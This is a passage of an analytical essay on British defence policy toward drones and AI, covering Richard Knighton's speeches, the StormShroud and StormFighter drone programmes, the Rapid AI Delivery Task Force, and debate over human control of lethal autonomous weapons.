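To fight this way, commanders need to share information and change plans quickly. Knighton's technical answer was NEXUS, the RAF's "combat cloud", which shares data between aircraft, sensors and commanders. It would form part of the government's digital targeting web, which is meant to let any sensor pass a target to any weapon, whichever service owns them. Jennings had already reported that NEXUS was ready, in *UK's Nexus combat cloud ready for operational use*, when Knighton's predecessor, Sir Mike Wigston, led the RAF.

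Knighton also wanted commanders to practise, and they could do some of that in Gladiator, a simulation that links crews in different places. He said bad weather had stopped some of the flying in the previous year's Cobra Warrior exercise, so the crews flew the full mission in Gladiator in real time. The RAF then combined the simulated picture with the real one and fed the result to the operations centre, so the command and intelligence teams could work as if all the aircraft were in the air.

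Knighton thought simulation was not enough because it might not expose all the frictions of a real operation. The United States had run Bamboo Eagle, an exercise with 175 aircraft from four countries, and he wanted Europe to pool its resources and create a similar exercise. NATO's air chiefs had discussed an area over the North Sea that they could open and close as needed, but the aviation agencies and airlines found this too difficult. Sweden and Finland had more space and were keen to help.

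Such a training area would also help with a problem in NATO's command structure. NATO organises its commands by region and by component, such as land or air, but the operations Knighton was describing cut across both. Faster networks and cheaper drones wouldn't settle who should give the orders. His example was Kaliningrad, a heavily defended Russian territory on the Baltic between Poland and Lithuania. NATO's land commander argued that the army alone should deal with the defences there. Knighton said the commander might be right but that nobody had tested the idea, and compared it with claiming that air power alone should stop a Russian invasion. "I don't know the answer to this NATO conundrum," he said.

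Knighton never mentioned artificial intelligence (AI) in the published text. He came closest when he said that simulation would let the RAF use "some of those tools that Keith and others talked about yesterday". "Keith" was evidently Keith Dear, founder of the company Cassi, whom the Air & Space Power Association's programme lists on the previous day's panel about autonomy, AI and ethics. The omission is a little surprising, because FlightGlobal reported that Wigston had spoken of connecting Gladiator to NEXUS to experiment with AI.

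### The minister's speech and the coverage

Luke Pollard, the armed forces minister, did talk about AI that morning, telling the conference that "autonomy, AI, and digitisation will define the bounds of the sky" (Pollard, 2025, *Minister for the Armed Forces speech*). His main lesson from the Strategic Defence Review was that every unit in every service would move to a mix of crewed, uncrewed and autonomous systems, instead of leaving autonomy to a few specialist units. He said the review called for investment in ACPs, and promised £1 billion for the targeting web. John Healey, the defence secretary, said in the RAF's magazine that the government would double its investment in autonomous systems to £4 billion over the parliament. In June 2026 the government announced more than £5 billion for drones over four years, according to *UK drone transformation to strengthen Armed Forces*.

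Knighton welcomed the review as a "radical shift for the UK", but said it repeated much of what air chiefs had argued at conferences for years. His successor, Harv Smyth, went further in *Chief of the Air Staff speech at DSEI 2025* (2025), saying that the review was based on the logic of the RAF's case.

Pollard said StormShroud had gone "from factory to front-line in record time", in contrast to the failing procurement system that he said Labour had inherited. But if the project took a year, as the RAF said, the RAF's requirement won approval around April 2024, about three months before Labour came to power. Knighton credited Beck's team and its attitude to risk, which fits the dates better.

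The UK Defence Journal covered that morning's two speeches separately, and its story about autonomy came from the minister's. *RAF chief proposes European exercise zone in Baltic* (Allison, 2025) covered Knighton's proposal for a European training area and the problem of command in NATO, but did not mention drones or StormShroud. The report on Pollard led with autonomous air power and presented StormShroud as his model for buying equipment, although it wrongly said that the government had announced the drone the week before.

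Allison quotes Knighton as saying at the end of the speech that thinking and practice "must begin now". Those words are not in the government's transcript, where he says that thinking and practice will enable allies "to deter, to fight and to win".

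## AI, human control and the drone programme since the speeches

Knighton became Chief of the Defence Staff in September 2025 and gave his first major speech in the post that month at DSEI, a London arms fair. He spoke about speed, complaining that defence had spent 25 years seeking more assurance and adding process, and had "prioritised cost and perfection over time" (Knighton, 2025, *Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton speech at DSEI*). He recommended the way established companies and newcomers had worked together on StormShroud, though he conceded that the biggest contractors might find this uncomfortable. He mentioned artificial intelligence (AI) once, in a list with robotics and other digital technologies.

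### The London Tech Week speech

Nine months later, on 10 June 2026, he gave a whole speech about AI. In *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week*, Knighton (2026) told engineers, investors and company founders that whichever side spreads and adopts technology faster will win. As evidence of the pace, he cited Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by academics. Models scored about 9% when it came out in January 2025, and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released the day before the speech, scored almost 60%. He also showed a chart of the length of task AI can complete by itself, which he said was doubling every four or five months in cyber security. If that trend held, the tasks would be five to eight times as long after a year, which is how long the RAF took to deliver StormShroud. Knighton wanted the forces to revise their assumptions about AI every six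 months.

He reasoned that plans and tactics are products of intelligence, so a force that keeps up with the best models will have an advantage over one that doesn't. He admitted that he was "perhaps swayed by the AI doomsters" and slightly hoped progress would slow. Even if it did, he said, existing models could transform warfare.

This is a good argument against falling behind, but it doesn't establish that the faster adopter wins. At DSEI, Knighton had said that incredible advances in technology had not been decisive for either side in Ukraine, probably because each side kept countering the other's. His main historical example has a similar weakness. Ukraine moved and hid its air defences just before the 2022 invasion, and he suggested that Russia might have found and destroyed them with the AI tools that American forces used against Iran in 2026. He may be right, but in July 2025 he had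 blamed Russia's failure on forces that fought separately and often hit or jammed their own side, and finding targets faster would not have fixed that.

In his two keynotes to the air chiefs, Knighton had talked about drones as aircraft the RAF needed to buy sooner. At London Tech Week he talked mostly about military decisions. He wanted AI to sift satellite images, intercepted signals and battlefield reports, and to suggest courses of action to commanders. He said that military headquarters consisted of "people enabled by technology" and that he wanted "technology enabled by people". He had briefly discussed AI for planning in his November 2024 lecture.

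His RAF example, Project Recap, also concerned data. It brings together data from frontline combat aircraft and uses AI models, some of them from financial technology, to spot anomalies in it. Knighton said this made the aircraft more survivable and more lethal, the same benefits he had earlier expected from drones. The navy was using AI in trials of uncrewed vessels that could navigate and act without human input. He called such projects impressive but small and partly experimental.

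### The task force

To speed up adoption, Knighton announced the Rapid AI Delivery Task Force (RAID), which reports directly to him. It can recruit outside the standard process, sign contracts and spend money without several layers of approval, and take problems straight to senior decision-makers. The UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline* describes these powers as "exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls".

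The task force is to combine intelligence from many sources, map who is transmitting and jamming on the battlefield, automate the planning of operations, and get swarms of AI-enabled drones into use. Automated planning would start with groups of AI agents in the Permanent Joint Headquarters, which runs British operations overseas. Knighton thought only the swarms might look technically hard to his audience. Of the four tasks, the swarms are also the closest to the RAF's autonomous collaborative platforms (ACPs), and he justified them in much the same way, arguing that existing forces "simply cannot generate sufficient scale".

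As air chief, he had wanted to accept less proof that a drone would work. He now extended that argument to AI across defence, saying that the forces should be prepared to run greater risks where the opportunity was greater. This changes who bears the risk, because a faulty jammer endangers British pilots, whereas an error in software that helps to choose targets can kill civilians.

Knighton reported one early result, faster delivery of AI models for detecting things underwater. On its *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)* page, the Ministry of Defence promises to measure success in "operational advantage delivered, not technology demonstrated". That summer the page gave a budget of £100 million and had a form for companies to submit ideas, but listed no completed projects.

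Some of those companies were sceptical. A week after the launch, Martin Coulter reported on the start-up news site Sifted that founders and investors had warned the ministry's slow buying could undermine the task force. City AM's *UK defence chief* cites a survey in which nearly nine in ten defence technology firms had faced funding delays or cuts. A small unit with special powers can avoid slow approvals for its own projects, but most suppliers would still depend on the ordinary system.

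### Accountability and control

In a short passage on human control, Knighton said that humans, not machines, were accountable for decisions, especially about lethal force, and that defence would ensure "context appropriate human involvement in the development of all AI enabled systems". The ministry's 2022 policy, as quoted in the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*, requires such involvement in "weapons which identify, select and attack targets". Read literally, Knighton's wording requires human involvement only in developing the weapon.

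He may have misspoken, since he presented this as existing policy. But his emphasis on accountability also leaves open whether a person must choose whom or what to attack, because an officer can be accountable for launching a drone that then picks its own target. City AM reported Knighton as saying that Britain would not let AI make kill decisions independently, which is a stronger promise than anything in the government's transcript.

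The gap matters because of an objection that Drone Wars UK raised to the RAF's plans in 2024. The group argued that the development of autonomous drones, armed and unarmed, was outpacing international talks on controlling them, and that once forces had deployed them it would be difficult, if not impossible, to "put them back in the box". It endorsed a campaign for new legal limits on autonomy in weapons. It fears that these aircraft will lead to weapons that select and attack targets without adequate human control. The group's *Killing By Code* calls the ministry's test of context-appropriate involvement "vague to the point of meaninglessness".

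The RAF's 2024 strategy for these drones contains little to answer this. In the foreword, Air Vice-Marshal Lincoln Taylor wrote that nearly two decades of flying remotely piloted aircraft had taught the service a great deal about the legal and ethical issues. He then listed "how to resolve debate on ethical and legal employment" among the outstanding questions, and the rest of the document does not address it. Yet the RAF set objectives for drones that carry out tasks "without continuous human control" and have "automatic target recognition".

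Those objectives do not commit the RAF to letting a drone decide to attack, because a drone can use software to recognise a radar and still need a person's permission to strike. In the strategy's lexicon, a human selects the actions of a conditionally autonomous system and supervises it. A highly autonomous system makes its own decisions in conditions that a human has specified, and a fully autonomous one does so in all conditions without supervision. The RAF did not say which level it wanted for an armed drone.

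In 2024 the government told the United Nations that it had no fully autonomous weapons and "no intention of developing them", according to the Financial Times. It defined these as weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement, or outside human responsibility and accountability. The policy therefore depends on what counts as context-appropriate human involvement, a phrase Drone Wars UK considers meaningless. An officer might, for example, send a drone to hunt for radars in a fixed area for one hour and attack the first it finds. The quoted policy leaves unclear whether the officer's choice of area, time and type of target would be sufficient involvement, or whether someone would also have to approve the strike.

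Al Carns, then armed forces minister, told the Financial Times in May 2026 that there must be a human in the loop, but that Britain needed "the ability to take the human out of the loop when required". He said this was consistent with current policy. Jessica Dorsey, a specialist in international law at Utrecht University, told the paper that removing humans from targeting could put significant pressure on the law governing responsibility and the protection of civilians. Queen Mary University of London's *Britain's plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* argues that the law requires human judgement, because attackers must do everything feasible to check that a target is military.

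The objection barely applies to StormShroud, which carries a jammer and no weapon. It is also weaker for attacks on air defences than for attacks on people, since a working military radar is comparatively easy to identify. Carns pointed out that some British missiles already fly ahead, identify targets and strike them. The objection is much stronger for a multi-purpose armed drone that might fly over civilian areas.

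Human approval may not be much of a safeguard if people have to give it too quickly. On 28 February 2026, in the Iran campaign that Knighton cited as an example of AI's benefits, an American missile strike hit a school in Minab and killed at least 157 people, most of them children. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* (2026) draws on a Bloomberg investigation, which found that staff had reassessed and approved more than a thousand potential targets in days, work that had taken weeks or months in earlier conflicts. Some staff expected Maven, the AI-enabled targeting system, to flag out-of-date information. Knighton mentioned the faster targeting in his speech but not the school. He couldn't have known the investigation's findings, which were published later, but the strike was already notorious.

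Each of the Ministry of Defence's major organisations has appointed a senior officer to oversee compliance with the ministry's ethical principles for AI, the UK Defence Journal reported. But the ministry's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a memo that Knighton signed with the defence secretary and others, still listed a legal and ethical framework among the things to "develop", and urged staff to be bold. Drone Wars UK also objects that the ministry has replaced its AI ethics panel with an expert group. This complaint is only partly fair, because the government says the new group builds on the panel's work and will include ethicists.

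The title of the 2025 air chiefs' panel on autonomy, AI and ethics doesn't show whether the speakers discussed drones that choose their own targets. When Knighton referred to the panel the next morning, he mentioned only the tools it had discussed.

International rules are unlikely to settle the matter soon. *Killer Robots and the Failure to Regulate AI Warfare* (Overton, November 2026) reported that governments had failed to agree binding rules after 13 years of UN talks. Outsiders also have trouble checking what Britain does under its own policy. Drone Wars UK says the ministry has refused to give any details of three RAF programmes involving AI: Deep Thought, Omnia and Organon.

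### StormFighter

The RAF's next drone will make the question of human control more pressing. In July 2025 the government issued a market notice for a Tier 2 drone, a type often called a loyal wingman, although the RAF's strategy had declared that term outdated. A year later Luke Pollard, by then minister for defence readiness and industry, announced the programme as StormFighter at the air chiefs' conference. He said the drone would be a "guardian angel" and an "attack dog" for crewed fighters, according to Axios' *British robo-wingmen are "very much today's business"* (2026).

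Wes Streeting gave more detail on 22 July, his second day as defence secretary. He said the drones would carry missiles, gather information and confuse the enemy (*Defence Secretary Wes Streeting MP, keynote speech at AGF Defence Summit*). They would fly five at a time, 500 miles ahead of the Typhoon pilots controlling them, and cost a fifth as much as a Typhoon.

That distance matters for human control. A direct radio link needs a roughly clear line between the two aircraft, so the curve of the Earth limits its range. An aircraft's radio horizon in miles is roughly the square root of twice its height in feet, and the maximum range is the sum of the two aircraft's horizons. Two aircraft at 40,000 feet can therefore communicate directly over about 566 miles. If the drone descends to 1,000 feet to avoid radar, the limit falls to about 328 miles, and beyond that the pilot needs a satellite or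 another aircraft to relay the signal. An enemy would try to jam any of these links, so the RAF has to decide in advance whether a drone that loses contact may still attack. While the link works, a pilot who is also flying a Typhoon has to supervise five drones.

The RAF's strategy had implied that a drone would cost roughly a tenth as much as a crewed aircraft. If a StormFighter costs a fifth as much as a Typhoon, losing a formation of five would cost the same as losing one Typhoon, though no pilot would be lost. Commanders might accept that for an important target, but they couldn't do it often.

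Britain has so far committed little money to collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), the category that includes StormFighter. The Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026) promises more than £5 billion for autonomous systems over four years. It gives £1.5 billion to the navy's mix of crewed and uncrewed vessels and £1.6 billion to army drones and AI-enabled targeting, but only £300 million to CCA. GCAP, the programme for the next crewed fighter, gets £8.6 billion, almost 29 times as much as CCA. Axios converts the £300 million to $404 million, about a fourteenth of the $5.8 billion that Knighton told MPs in 2024 the United States was setting aside for its equivalent. The British money can start a programme but seems unlikely to pay for a large fleet.

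The dates have also slipped from the RAF's original plan. Under the strategy, Tier 2 drones were to be a critical component of the combat fleet by 2030, but in the investment plan the government promised only a demonstrator flying by "at least 2030". Breaking Defense (2026) noted that Britain had committed to such a demonstrator before, in Project Mosquito, and then cancelled it.

Streeting's date is more recent and more ambitious. He wanted a demonstrator in the air in 2027 and StormFighter operational by the end of the decade, though he called this an "ambition" and was the third defence secretary that summer. His timetable could technically meet the 2030 target if the first few aircraft count, but a newly operational type is some way from being critical to the fleet.

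216 Squadron's experience with StormShroud suggests the last stage will be slow. A year after that much simpler drone officially entered service, the squadron was still refining how to use it. In June 2026 the UK government said it would bring StormShroud into service "this year", although the prime minister had celebrated its entry into service in May 2025. StormFighter is a faster, armed aircraft, so the RAF will have more to test and learn.

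BAE Systems may help to shorten the wait. The company unveiled an uncrewed fighter called Brontanax on the day of Streeting's speech (Young, 2026, *UK's BAE enters uncrewed fighter competition with 'Brontanax'*). BAE is funding the aircraft with its own money, and Aviation Week expects it to give the RAF its first operational experience with CCA (*Brontanax Is Leading UK RAF Toward Autonomous Air Combat*).
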